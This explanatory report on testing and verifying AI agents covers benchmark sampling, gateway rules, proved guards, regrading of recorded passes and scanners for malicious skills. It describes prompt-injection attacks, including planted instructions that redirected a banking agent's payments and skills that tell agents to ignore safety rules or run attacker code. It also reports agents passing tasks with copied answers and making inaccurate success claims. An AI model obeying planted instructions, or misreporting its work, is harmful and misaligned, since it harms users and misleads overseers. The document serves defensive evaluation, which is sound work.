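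Huang considered a share of the tasks sufficient if the rule contradicted the full benchmark in at most 5% of cases in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons open. For deciding only which agent scored higher, the smallest sufficient share was:

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | more than 95% |

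The τ-bench figure comes from only four agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the rule made few errors using a quarter of the tasks, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided, so the low error rate alone would make the method seem far more useful than it was.

The required share also depends on how large a difference matters. On SWE-bench Lite, it fell to 55% for testing whether one agent was more than 5 points better, and to 35% for more than 10 points. On SWE-bench Verified it stayed at 90%, which suggests that the rule about covering every software project was partly responsible.

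Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never covered the different areas of customer service properly. In four of the five cases where one agent was more than 5 points better, a tester using only these tasks would have concluded that it was not.

Huang's error rates measure agreement with the full benchmark, which may itself be wrong about which agent is better. The full results usually contain one run per task, so an agent that is ahead by two or three tasks might be behind if the benchmark were run again. The need for 90% of the tasks to reproduce such a result may be due more to the benchmark's noise than to the method.

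For a claim that allows no failures, there is a simple saving that adds no error. Once the refund agent fails one of its 299 runs, it cannot pass the test, so the shop can stop. The expected number of runs is:

(1 − p²⁹⁹) / (1 − p)

An agent with a pass rate of 90% would need 10 runs on average, and one with 99% would need 95. The shop saves most on bad agents, but it learns less about how bad they are. It also has to wait for each result before starting the next run, so testing can take months if every run lasts a day. Doing ten runs at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

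### Dividing a budget among many agents

A buyer with dozens of candidates can use successive halving to narrow the field without paying for a precise score for each. The method gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the half with the lower pass rates, and divides the next part of the budget among the rest. It repeats this until one candidate is left or the money runs out.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested the method on HAL's stored results. Running all 34 entries on 48 SWE-bench tasks had cost $5,400. Successive halving reached their target with $354 worth of runs, 6.6% of that amount. Random selection of tasks needed $756, and a version of Ndzomga's method needed $655.

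The target was for the chosen agent, in 80% of cases, to be affordable and not significantly less accurate than the best affordable agent. This was fairly lenient, because 48 tasks are too few to detect any but large differences. Even if every task on which two agents' results differ favours the same agent, six such tasks are needed for significance at the 5% level, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is 3.1% and five would give 6.3%. The smallest detectable gap is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. One entry that cost $34 per benchmark pass counted as an acceptable choice although it was 14.6 points behind the leader, which cost $171.

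With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving chose the best affordable agent 60.5% of the time, and on average its choice was 1.4 points worse than that agent. That seems good enough for a first selection.

These results assume that the buyer knows the cost of each run in advance. When the buyer doesn't, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied on all seven. It also exceeded a budget of about $540 on SWE-bench every time, by an average of $3. The winner's measured pass rate will tend to be too high, because the method keeps agents that were lucky in the early rounds. A buyer who wants to know how good the winner is should test it again on new tasks.

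### Absolute pass rates and rare harm

Methods that preserve a ranking often distort the pass rate. Suppose the refund agent passes 99% of 80 easy tasks and 60% of 20 medium tasks. Its overall pass rate is 91%, but a test with only the medium tasks would give 60%. Ndzomga corrects for this with a formula fitted to earlier agents' results. The formula explained 90% of the variation in full scores when it had been fitted to similar agents, but only 65% for agents with new scaffolds. On one web benchmark, its predictions for a new scaffold were worse than using the average score, though the ranking was still accurate.

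Early stopping causes smaller errors, but they can still be too large for a strict claim. At the 0.95 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 20.4% of runs as successes, and 6.1% of those predictions were wrong, so about 1.2% of all runs were failures recorded as passes. This hardly affects a comparison between agents that score 60% and 70%, but a claim of 99% allows only 1% of runs to fail. The error would probably be smaller for a better agent, which would have fewer failures to misjudge. A tester can avoid recording failures as passes by stopping only the runs predicted to fail. Every recorded pass then comes from a complete run, and any wrong predictions make the agent look worse than it is.

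Running a random sample of the tasks makes the estimated pass rate less precise but does not bias it. Better use of the prompt cache reduces the cost without losing any evidence.

Any method that reduces the number of runs makes rare harm harder to find. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a test with 500 runs has a 39% chance of including such a run. Removing 58% of the tasks, the median reduction in Ndzomga's study, lowers this chance to 19%. The tasks his method removes include the easy ones, which a shop would be most likely to let an agent do unsupervised.

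Stopping a run early can hide harm even on the tasks that remain. The coding agent that made its repair at step 23 could have deleted a file at step 40, and EarlyEval would have recorded a pass. EarlyEval predicts only the benchmark's result, so it would not flag such an action.

Storing complete trajectories can also save money, because a developer who later thinks of a new kind of harm, such as the agent reading another customer's order, can search the old runs for it with a script instead of paying to run the agent again. Hugging Face argues for sharing these records in a common format, because laboratories, universities and auditors often pay separately for nearly the same runs.

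## What deterministic checks establish and what they miss

Some deterministic checks use a script to search old trajectories. Others examine the agent's files before it runs, or a tool call when the agent attempts it. All of these checks avoid the sampling problem of repeated runs, but each covers only the conditions someone wrote it to test.

| What the check examines | Examples | What a pass establishes |
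|---|---|---|
| The agent before it runs | hash, signature, schema, static analysis | The files are the approved ones, or the analysis found none of the faults it looks for |
| An action as the agent attempts it | permission check, value limit | This action satisfies the rules |
| The finished record | re-running the grader, tracing where an answer came from | This run satisfied the rules |

### A refund limit in tests and in the tool

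Suppose the shop forbids refunds of $500 or more. By the rule of three, about 3,000 test runs without a violation support the claim that at least 99.9% of runs stay under the limit. At $0.44 per run, using the agent's model for these tests would cost about $1,300.

The shop can instead enforce the limit between the agent and the refund tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway, sold by Amazon's cloud business, that checks each tool call against written rules and refuses any call that no rule allows. In an example from AWS, the user "refund-agent" may process a refund only if the amount is below $500. If a customer talks the model into a $5,000 refund, the gateway will refuse the call. The limit holds in every run, including runs unlike any in the test, as long as the code is correct and the agent has no other way to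 pay.

An agent that also holds the password to the payment system could bypass the gateway, so the shop has to check which other routes exist. Checking the rule itself is much easier than testing the agent. The same call always gets the same answer, so one attempt each at $499.99, $500 and $500.01 is enough to show how the rule treats those amounts. These attempts would also expose a mistake over units, such as setting the limit to 500 when the tool counts in cents, which makes the limit $5.

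The rule checks each call separately, so ten refunds of $499 would not break it. Cedar, the language of these rules, has no loops or stored state, which keeps the rules fast and easy to analyse. In 2026 AWS released a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can take the agent's earlier actions into account, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). One example from AWS allows a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. The agent can still send money to the wrong account if it looks up that account's balance first. AWS also warns that these rules do not control requests between a gateway and its targets in different accounts or regions.

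A rule also depends on where its information comes from. The gateway reads some facts, such as a customer's tier, from an identity token that the model cannot alter, but it reads the details of the refund from the model's tool call. This is harmless for the refund amount, because the tool pays whatever amount is in the call. But another of AWS's example rules is supposed to block every refund made more than 90 days after the order, and the order date is also part of the tool call. A model that supplies the wrong date could get an old order refunded, unless the refund tool checks the date against the shop's records.

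Neither the 3,000 clean runs nor the enforced limit shows that the right customer got the money. A $54.04 refund to someone other than Davis would pass the $500 limit. Rejecting cards outside the customer's profile would prevent that, but the agent could still refund Davis for the wrong order.

### Checking an agent before it runs

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the shop stores hashes of the agent's instructions, scaffold and tool list alongside its test results, it can later confirm that it is still using the files it tested. A signature on the files also shows who issued them. A schema check confirms that a file or tool call has the required fields and types of value. None of these checks shows that the contents are good. A shop that rents its model cannot hash it, so it has to trust the provider's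 version name.

Static analysis looks for faults in an agent's configuration without running the agent. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes three checks it could make on a refund workflow. The amount must be above zero and no larger than the order total. The order number must come from an earlier look-up or from the customer, so that the model cannot invent one. No path may reach the refund tool before the shop has confirmed that the item came back. A warning means that the configuration permits a bad run, even if none has happened yet.

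*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, an analyser for agents that follow a fixed workflow. APSIS converts the code into a graph of steps and searches it for known fault patterns. The paper's main example is based on a real incident in which a loop ran up a bill of $47,000. An "analyze" step passes its output to a "verify" step, which always sends it back. Each step looks correct by itself, but the graph has no exit from the loop. A single test run with a spending cap would also have exposed this fault, because it affects every run that reaches the loop. Static analysis is more useful for faults on branches that test runs seldom reach.

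The researchers tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions. It found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It took 0.7 seconds per workflow. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows. A clean report is useful but does not prove a workflow is sound, because APSIS missed about one fault in six. It would probably miss a larger share of all the faults developers encounter, because the researchers counted only those that leave a recognisable sign in the workflow before it runs.

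About three quarters of the faults in the survey could not be found by examining only the connections between steps. For example, two steps that run at the same time may both write to one variable, and whether one result overwrites the other depends on how the framework merges them. Checks that also took such behaviour into account found 46 faults that checks of the connections alone missed.

*AgentFlow* (2026), another analyser, traces how text in a prompt can reach a tool, and it found 238 risky paths in real agent programs. Finding out how often a model would follow such a path takes test runs. *Agentproof* (2026) checks only properties of the workflow graph that do not depend on what the model writes. It can check these exhaustively, which no number of runs could do. But much of what the shop wants to know, such as whether the agent told Davis the right amounts, does depend on what the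 model writes.

Barke and Murali also point out that agents can change their own memory, plans or instructions while they work. The files in use a week later may then differ from the ones that passed the analysis. Comparing hashes at the start of each session would reveal the change, though not whether it was harmful.

### Proving that a guard follows its rules

Some guards check an action against the whole history of the run. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Before a retail exchange, the guard checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. It takes these facts from the shop's database and the guard's own event log, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed does not affect the check. If a fact is missing,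 the guard blocks the call.

The researchers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the guard allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. The proof covers every possible history, including those that have never been tested. It assumes that the guard has access to the true state of the database and that every call with consequences goes through the guard. It does not check whether the rules themselves are right.

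In tests with five Qwen models, agents without the guard executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and agents with it executed none. The zero is expected, because the same rules decide which calls to block and which to count. A language model judge also compared the executed calls with the policy as written in English. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without the guard and 6.5% of runs with it, when the guard explained its refusals. Some of the violations found in runs with the guard may be the judge's mistakes, but others are probably real, because the formal rules cover only the part of the policy that can be enforced through tools.

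With the guard, the share of tasks that agents completed in τ²-bench fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was much larger on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that try to mislead agents, where the agents had permission only to read data. The share of legitimate tasks completed there fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before only in telecom, where those tasks require no changes to data.

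A proved program can still fail in ways the proof does not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for faults in a proved version of the compression library zlib. The proved code had no memory errors in 105 million executions, but the search found two bugs outside the proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed to be correct.

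The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The newsletter Computer Things describes such bugs as far rarer than the other ways in which proved code goes wrong, and gives an example of a wrong specification. A function named "inc" should add 1 to a number but subtracts 1. It is still provably correct if the specification requires only that it return a whole number when given one.

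### Incomplete rules and wrong rules

Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that is allowed to reply to an email only after reading it. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and then replies. It has obeyed the rule, because the rule does not mention passwords. AWS's gateway forbids every action that no rule allows. This would stop the leak if leaking the password required a separate action, but not if the agent put the password in the permitted reply.

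*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar gap in rules used to protect a banking agent. The rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. In 288 attempts, attackers who planted instructions in the agent's data never got money sent to their own account, but in 8 of them the agent sent the payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. The same rules also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, and the rules could not distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

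A wrong rule gives the wrong answer every time. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules for the gate. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked all tools until the user had logged in, including the two that perform the login, so no customer could have logged in. A shop would notice this on the first run, but it might not notice a rule that is too permissive, because the agent would keep working.

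Their program repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because of faults it could detect from the rules and the tool descriptions. AWS's software performs related checks. It can find a refund rule that can never apply because it requires the customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, or a discount rule that allows every request. Neither program can check whether the shop intended the limit to be $500.

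Other faults appear only in use. One of Yu and colleagues' development rules looked sound but refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs that had completed their task. They discovered this by replaying the rules over stored trajectories, which required no new runs. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model wrote code to check an airline agent's changes to the database. At first the code raised false alarms on 11.3% of correct changes. After the model saw some of the flagged calls and revised the code once, the rate on new tasks was 1.4%. At that rate, 10,000 correct changes a day would produce 140 false alarms.

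Good rules can still improve an agent considerably. Yu and colleagues' gate cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the τ²-bench airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The ratio of pass^5 to the average pass rate rose from 0.51 to 0.67, so the agent also became more dependable over repeated runs. The checks take microseconds. But the remaining 6.9% in retail was 40 of 582 calls, and finding them required running the agent and comparing its calls with a fuller version of the policy.

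### Checking the finished record

Finished runs are harder to judge by fixed rules, because an agent can do a task correctly in several ways. A script that checks for a fixed sequence of screens may fail a good run because an extra loading screen appears. GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* proposes using 2 to 10 successful runs to learn which steps are essential. A step counts as essential if every path to success in those runs goes through it. A new run passes if it contains all the essential steps in the right order.

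In GitHub's tests, this method classified all runs correctly, whereas the agent's own reports of success were correct 82.2% of the time. However, the list of essential steps is estimated from repeated runs. If the list is built from five good runs, an optional step that occurs in 70% of good runs has a 17% chance of appearing in all five. The check would then treat that step as essential and fail good runs that skip it. The check also ignores extra steps, so an agent that reached every required screen but deleted a file on the way would pass. Nor is the check fully deterministic, because a language model may have to decide whether two screenshots that look different show the same state.

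An October 2026 study by Sediqin and colleagues shows how much checks of the finished record can find and how much requires new runs. They tested five agents, each with a different model, on 108 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. They ran 50 of the tasks five times with each agent and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail bands. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of these tasks landed in more than one band across the five runs.

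They then checked the recorded passes on these 50 tasks, and did the same for public results from five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench. The table applies their checks one after another:

| Recorded passes left | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 84 | 180 |
| After re-running the grader on the saved output | 50 | 156 |
| After also requiring a stable result over five runs | 34 | 90 |
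| After also checking the source of the answer and the agent's claims | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

On Agents' Last Exam, re-running the grader removed the most passes. In 23 of the 34 cases, the grader failed an output that had been recorded as a pass. Most of the other 11 came from tasks whose grader could not run offline. On Terminal-Bench, repeated runs removed the most passes. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes there, 21 were on tasks that it failed in at least one of the five runs.

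Sediqin and colleagues attribute 77% of the rejected passes on the first benchmark and 87% on the second to deterministic checks alone. They count the stability check as deterministic because a fixed rule compares the results of five runs of the agent, but those results vary. Re-grading, which doesn't require repeated runs, accounts for only 52% and 23% of the rejections. When the researchers ran the grader five times on the same output, the verdict was identical for all 108 tasks. When they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks, 25% of the tasks changed band. In a second set of runs on 50 of those tasks, 46% did.

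The stability rule is also strict. On Terminal-Bench, the recorded pass is one of the five runs, so the other four must pass as well. An agent with a 90% pass rate on a task would fail this check 34% of the time. In one case the rule was too lenient. A Gemini run had a perfect score on record, but all five repeats scored zero. The rule checks only whether the repeats agree, so it counted the result as stable, and the pass is among the 19 that cleared every check.

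The third kind of check looks for answers that the agent did not work out. A program searches the trajectory for each value in the answer and records whether it came from executed code, from something the agent read, or from text the agent typed. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks with a value given in the prompt, although the task required the agent to compute it. Re-grading confirmed the pass because the value was correct. Repeating the task also revealed a problem, since two of the five new runs scored zero.

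Tracing can miss a made-up number if the agent puts it into a script and runs the script. When the researchers planted the right answer in runs that had passed the check, tracing flagged 36 of 38 cases where the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where executed code had written it. Most of the flagged runs also depended on the votes of a language model, although human reviewers agreed with the verdicts on all 63 flagged runs from two of the agents.

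### System calls and malicious instructions

An attacker can hide something harmful in an agent skill's scripts or written instructions. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated with a language model. They ran each generated skill in an isolated environment and recorded its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The record shows, for example, whether a skill that is supposed to send passwords to a certain address connected to that address.

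Using this evidence, the researchers confirmed 94.5% of attacks in code, typically with seven matching signs each. Attacks that consist only of instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules, may leave no system calls to match. For these, the researchers had a language model judge the agent's replies, and they confirmed 75.8%. That figure includes attacks that the agent recognised and refused, so it is not the share that succeeded. Two reviewers examined 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed that all were malicious.

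A recorded connection to an attacker's server is conclusive evidence about that run. A run without one does not show that the skill is safe, because the skill might connect only on a later run or in response to a different request. One real skill changed the agent's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code.

Guo and colleagues also tested scanners that are meant to detect malicious skills. The first four in the table work without a language model, and the last two use one:

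| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | 35.6% | 384 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a model | 98.4% | 937 |

Cisco's static scanner detected 46.9% of the attacks in code but only 18.7% of those in instructions. VirusTotal did far better on 703 malicious skills that people had published, detecting 87.9%. Nearly all of those deliver malware, which VirusTotal recognises, so a registry that tested it only on past attacks would overestimate how well it detects attacks in general.

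Harmless skills also install programs, run commands and ask for passwords. Whether such an action is malicious depends on whether the skill's stated purpose justifies it, and Guo and colleagues argue that no rule about a single line of code or text can decide this. Barke and Murali describe the same problem for a cooking agent, where a fallible model may have to judge conditions such as "rotten food". A fixed rule can forbid the agent from serving rotten food, but it is only as reliable as the model's classification of the food.

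False alarms also matter more when few skills are malicious. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk survey that found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%. If a registry received 1,000 skills of which 20 were malicious, Sentry's scanner with a model would detect nearly all 20 but also flag about 230 harmless ones. Snyk's scanner would flag only about 20 harmless skills but would miss 14 malicious ones.

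## How much weight a test result can carry as trust evidence

A shop that buys a refund agent seldom sees the vendor's trajectories. It may have only the vendor's statement that the agent passed its tests. Before the shop can use that statement, it needs to know what the vendor tested, how often and under what rules. A usable report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model name, provider and test dates; hashes of the instructions, scaffold and 15 tools |
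| Tasks | 299 requests drawn at random from last year's customer messages, none of them used to adjust the agent |
| Runs | 304 started; 5 timed out, and the vendor repeated them; 299 passed |
| Stopping rule | One completed run per task, fixed in advance |
| Grader | A script that missed 3 of 50 planted failures |
| Interval | Pass rate of at least 99%, or 96.5% if the timeouts count as failures (95% confidence) |
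| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, scaffold or tools, and in any case after 90 days |

### Why each item matters

Most of these items also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model with different context limits or numerical precision, which can materially change the results.

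The shop also needs to know whether the vendor adjusted the agent on the tasks it reports. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result, though it says the size of each set matters more than the percentages. A benchmark of 100 tasks would leave only 20 to 30 for the final test, and even passing all of them would support a pass rate of only 86% to 90%. A vendor with a small benchmark therefore has to write more tasks to support a stronger claim.

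If the vendor leaves out the five timeouts in the example, the record shows no failures and supports a claim of 99%. If timeouts count as failures, the agent passed 294 of 299 first attempts, which supports a claim of only 96.5%. A customer whose refund never arrives would probably count the timeout as a failure. Discarding some runs is legitimate, because evaluators normally start with small runs to find bugs in the test. The Network recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, but this helps only if the vendor applies the label before it knows the result.

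Even an accurate count can mislead without a stopping rule. Suppose a vendor repeats the Davis task, restarting the count after every failure, until the agent passes 59 times in a row, the number that supports a claim of 95%. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would reach that streak after about 5,000 runs on average, costing about $2,200 at $0.44 a run. The vendor could then truthfully report the streak without mentioning the earlier failures.

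The grader's mistakes also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the grader passes a share b of the runs it should fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is multiplied by 1/(1 − b). If the minimum success rate we can claim is 99% with a perfect grader, it falls to 98.9% with a script that misses 3 failures in 50, and to 98% with a grader that misses half of all failures.

The Network asks evaluators to compare an automated grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. This is a good way to measure how often the grader rejects good work. But 100 runs by an agent that passes 99% of the time contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate how often the grader misses failures. The vendor has to add known failures to the sample to measure that.

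### How a result expires

A test result remains true of the version the vendor tested, but the shop may no longer be using that version. If the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit, the 299 runs can't show whether the agent would misuse it, because the agent didn't have the tool in those runs. Results on the old tasks may change too, because the model now reads the new tool's description in every run and might offer Davis credit instead of a refund.

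A model update can have a similar effect. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues recommend retesting at regular intervals, because providers update their models often and newer versions are not always more reliable. For the refund agent, rerunning the existing tasks would cost less than $300.

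Some changes are unannounced. The Network warns that a provider's configuration changes or a bug in the software that runs the model can degrade it in ways that are hard to see in average scores. An expiry date limits how long the shop relies on an outdated result, although any number of days is a guess about how soon something will change.

A few test runs every day can reveal a large change sooner. With 20 runs a day, an agent that passes 99% of the time will fail at least once on 18% of days. If its pass rate falls to 95%, that rises to 64% of days. The shop would need several days to recognise a decline from 99% to 95%, but would notice a fall to 50% at once.

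An expired test result can still matter for actions the agent took before the result expired. Li and Xia distinguish between a record's status at the time of an event and its status when someone inspects it. If the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the test report is still relevant to a refund the agent made on Monday, but not to one it made on Thursday.

Deterministic checks expire for different reasons. The $500 limit at the gateway still applies after a model update, because the gateway applies the same rule whichever model makes the call. But the limit does not cover the new tool for issuing store credit. A gateway that refuses every call without a matching rule would block the tool until someone wrote a rule for it, while a more permissive gateway would let the agent issue any amount of credit.

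### What a second party can repeat

If the vendor signs its report, anyone with the vendor's public key can verify the signature and will get the same answer. A valid signature proves who issued the report, but not that it is true. Li and Xia point out that a compromised system can sign an invented event, leave out an inconvenient one or give different accounts to different recipients. They recommend evidence that does not depend on the producer's signature alone, such as the other party's records or a qualified assessor's statement of what they did and did not examine.

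An outsider can repeat the different parts of a behavioural test to different degrees:

| What the outsider does | What to expect if the report is honest | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the signature | The same answer | Whether the contents are true |
| Grades the saved trajectories again | The same verdicts, if the grader is a script | Whether the trajectories are genuine and complete |
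| Runs the agent again | A similar pass rate | The exact pass rate |

Regrading recorded runs is cheap and can expose serious faults. When Sediqin and colleagues regraded 84 recorded passes, 34 no longer passed. A vendor could still fabricate a trajectory that deserves to pass, or withhold the ones that don't.

Running the agent again provides independent evidence, but a small sample leaves much uncertain. Suppose the vendor reports a pass rate of 95% and the shop gets 18 passes in 20 runs. An agent with a true rate of 95% would do that badly or worse 26% of the time, while one with a true rate of 85% would do that well or better 40% of the time, so the shop's result is compatible with both an honest report and a considerable exaggeration. Rerunning with the same seeds would in principle reproduce each trajectory exactly, but only if the shop ran the same model and software on the same hardware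 in a deterministic mode.

Repeating a test also requires access to the tasks. If the vendor publishes them, developers can adjust the next version to pass them, and new models may be trained on them. The Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. An independent assessor with a private set of tasks could do the repeat runs, but the shop would then have to trust the assessor.

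### Four levels for agent skills

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a way to record how much evidence supports an agent skill. Each skill has a signed manifest, a file that lists the actions the skill may need, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The manifest also states one of four levels, which determines when the agent needs a person's approval for an action that it cannot undo:

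| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions on the skill's list |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person must approve each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | Automatic approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | Automatic approval, plus a check of the log during the session |
| Formal | A program has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | The same as for "tested" |

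Metere writes that higher levels give the software more latitude, but under the detailed rules "tested" gives it no more than "declared" does and only adds a check. A signer's word already removes the need for the person's approval, so the test matters mainly to a relying party who wants better evidence than the signer's word.

To earn the "tested" level, a skill must pass a test in which several agents take turns for a number of rounds, with instructions that encourage them to delete or alter files. A program then compares the files with the log. Every change must match an action logged as approved and completed, and every such action must match a change. A single mismatch fails the skill. Metere sets no minimum number of rounds, and the paper's simulations used 5 to 25. Even if the rounds were independent, 25 clean rounds would support only the claim that less than 11% of rounds go wrong.

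In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison found every planted fault and raised no false alarms. This is expected, because each planted fault was a mismatch between the log and the files, which is what the program looks for. The result shows that the comparison works, but it does not measure how often a "tested" skill later misbehaves. Metere also acknowledges that the comparison ignores the content of an action. If someone approved a refund of $54.04 and the agent sent $5,404 to the same card, the log and the outcome would still match. The "tested" level also does not show that a skill improves the agent's work, which the betting exams for skill registries measure.

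The level applies only to the exact skill tested, and any change to the skill voids it. This expiry rule is sensible, but it does not cover a change of model. Metere, whose company makes the software the schema builds on, designed the schema to work with any model, and the manifest's required fields do not include one. A skill therefore keeps its level when the shop switches models, although the new model may follow the same instructions differently. A relying party would do better to treat the level as valid only for the model used in the test.

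### An envelope of evidence for one action

In September 2026, Li and Xia proposed a "trust-evidence envelope", a collection of evidence about a single action that one organisation's agent takes in another's system. The envelope starts with a manifest that specifies the parties, the action and the purpose for which someone will rely on the evidence. Each party then adds its own signed statements. For Davis's refund, the shop could state that it had authorised the agent to make refunds, and the payment company could state what its system received and paid.

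No party can overwrite another's statement, so if the agent's log shows a blocked payment and the payment company's log shows a completed one, both remain visible. A correction must identify the statement it corrects. A test report could go into the envelope as a statement of assurance, which must include its method, period, assumptions and limits.

Li and Xia also describe how to test software that implements the envelope. Before anyone sees an output, the testers must fix the number of runs, any seeds they can control, the model's sampling settings, the rules for retries and timeouts, how to reset the environment, and how to combine the results. They must keep the record of every run and report each percentage with its numerator, denominator and number of exclusions. Under these rules, the testers would have settled in advance how to count the five timeouts, and a vendor could not restart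 the count after a failure. As written, the rules would also exclude sequential tests, where the number of runs depends on the results, although a stopping rule declared in advance would protect the relying party equally well.

The recipient can rely on each item of evidence, reject it, call it uncertain or escalate it to whoever settles disputes. It may do any of the last three even when a statement has a valid signature. The protocol also sets four requirements that must each be met, however good the average is. One is that an outside party can reach the right conclusion without access to the tested system's private data.

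Li and Xia propose a design but present no prototype or measurements, and they do not specify how many runs are enough. The envelope can help the payment company decide whether the shop authorised a particular refund, but the company would need benchmark results to estimate how often the agent refunds the wrong amount.

### What official guidance asks for

The Network published its guidance in July 2026. It was the group's first best-practice document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Network asks evaluators to run several trials of each test item, state how many they ran, and report standard errors or intervals. It sets no minimum and advises evaluators to weigh the number of trials against their budget. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although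 the Network writes that its practices apply to many of them.

NIST's main document on the subject, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The Network's July guidance still cited that draft. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover both language models and agents. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, they include reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims.

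The statistical report by Keller and colleagues, which NIST published as NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, demonstrates methods for estimating uncertainty on 22 models and three benchmarks. Two other NIST drafts from 2026 cover related subjects. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, a method for organisations to design their own evaluations, which was open for comment until 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do something, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

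The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models. According to the Network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the test is supposed to measure and not a flaw in the test, and externally valid if it also holds in real use. The code does not directly cover a shop's refund agent, but the shop could ask its vendor to demonstrate the same three things. For most agents, reproducibility would have to mean a similar pass rate rather than identical runs.

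Rabanser and colleagues want NIST to go further and standardise tests of agents' reliability. Their protocol runs each task five times. That is enough to reveal large inconsistencies across a benchmark, but not to certify an agent's reliability on any single task.

### Checks first or tests first

A shop has good reason to put deterministic checks first, because it can apply them itself instead of trusting the vendor, and because a correctly enforced limit holds even when a customer tries to trick the agent. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that instructions alone cannot secure an agent, because attackers can get a model to disregard them. They recommend building resilient systems around imperfect models, with external safeguards as a backstop. Metere adds that people who must approve every irreversible action soon approve everything without thinking,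 so human review cannot replace good checks. On this view, tests supplement these checks by helping the shop choose among agents whose power to do harm it has already limited.

But an agent that refuses every refund would also stay below the $500 limit. Someone has to run an agent to find out whether it understands what Davis wants and chooses the return over the exchange. Checking its consistency also requires running it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. Each decision could satisfy every rule about amounts and cards, and the problem would appear only when someone repeated the request. Rabanser and colleagues also consider this inconsistency a legal risk, and cite a 2024 Canadian decision that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answers.

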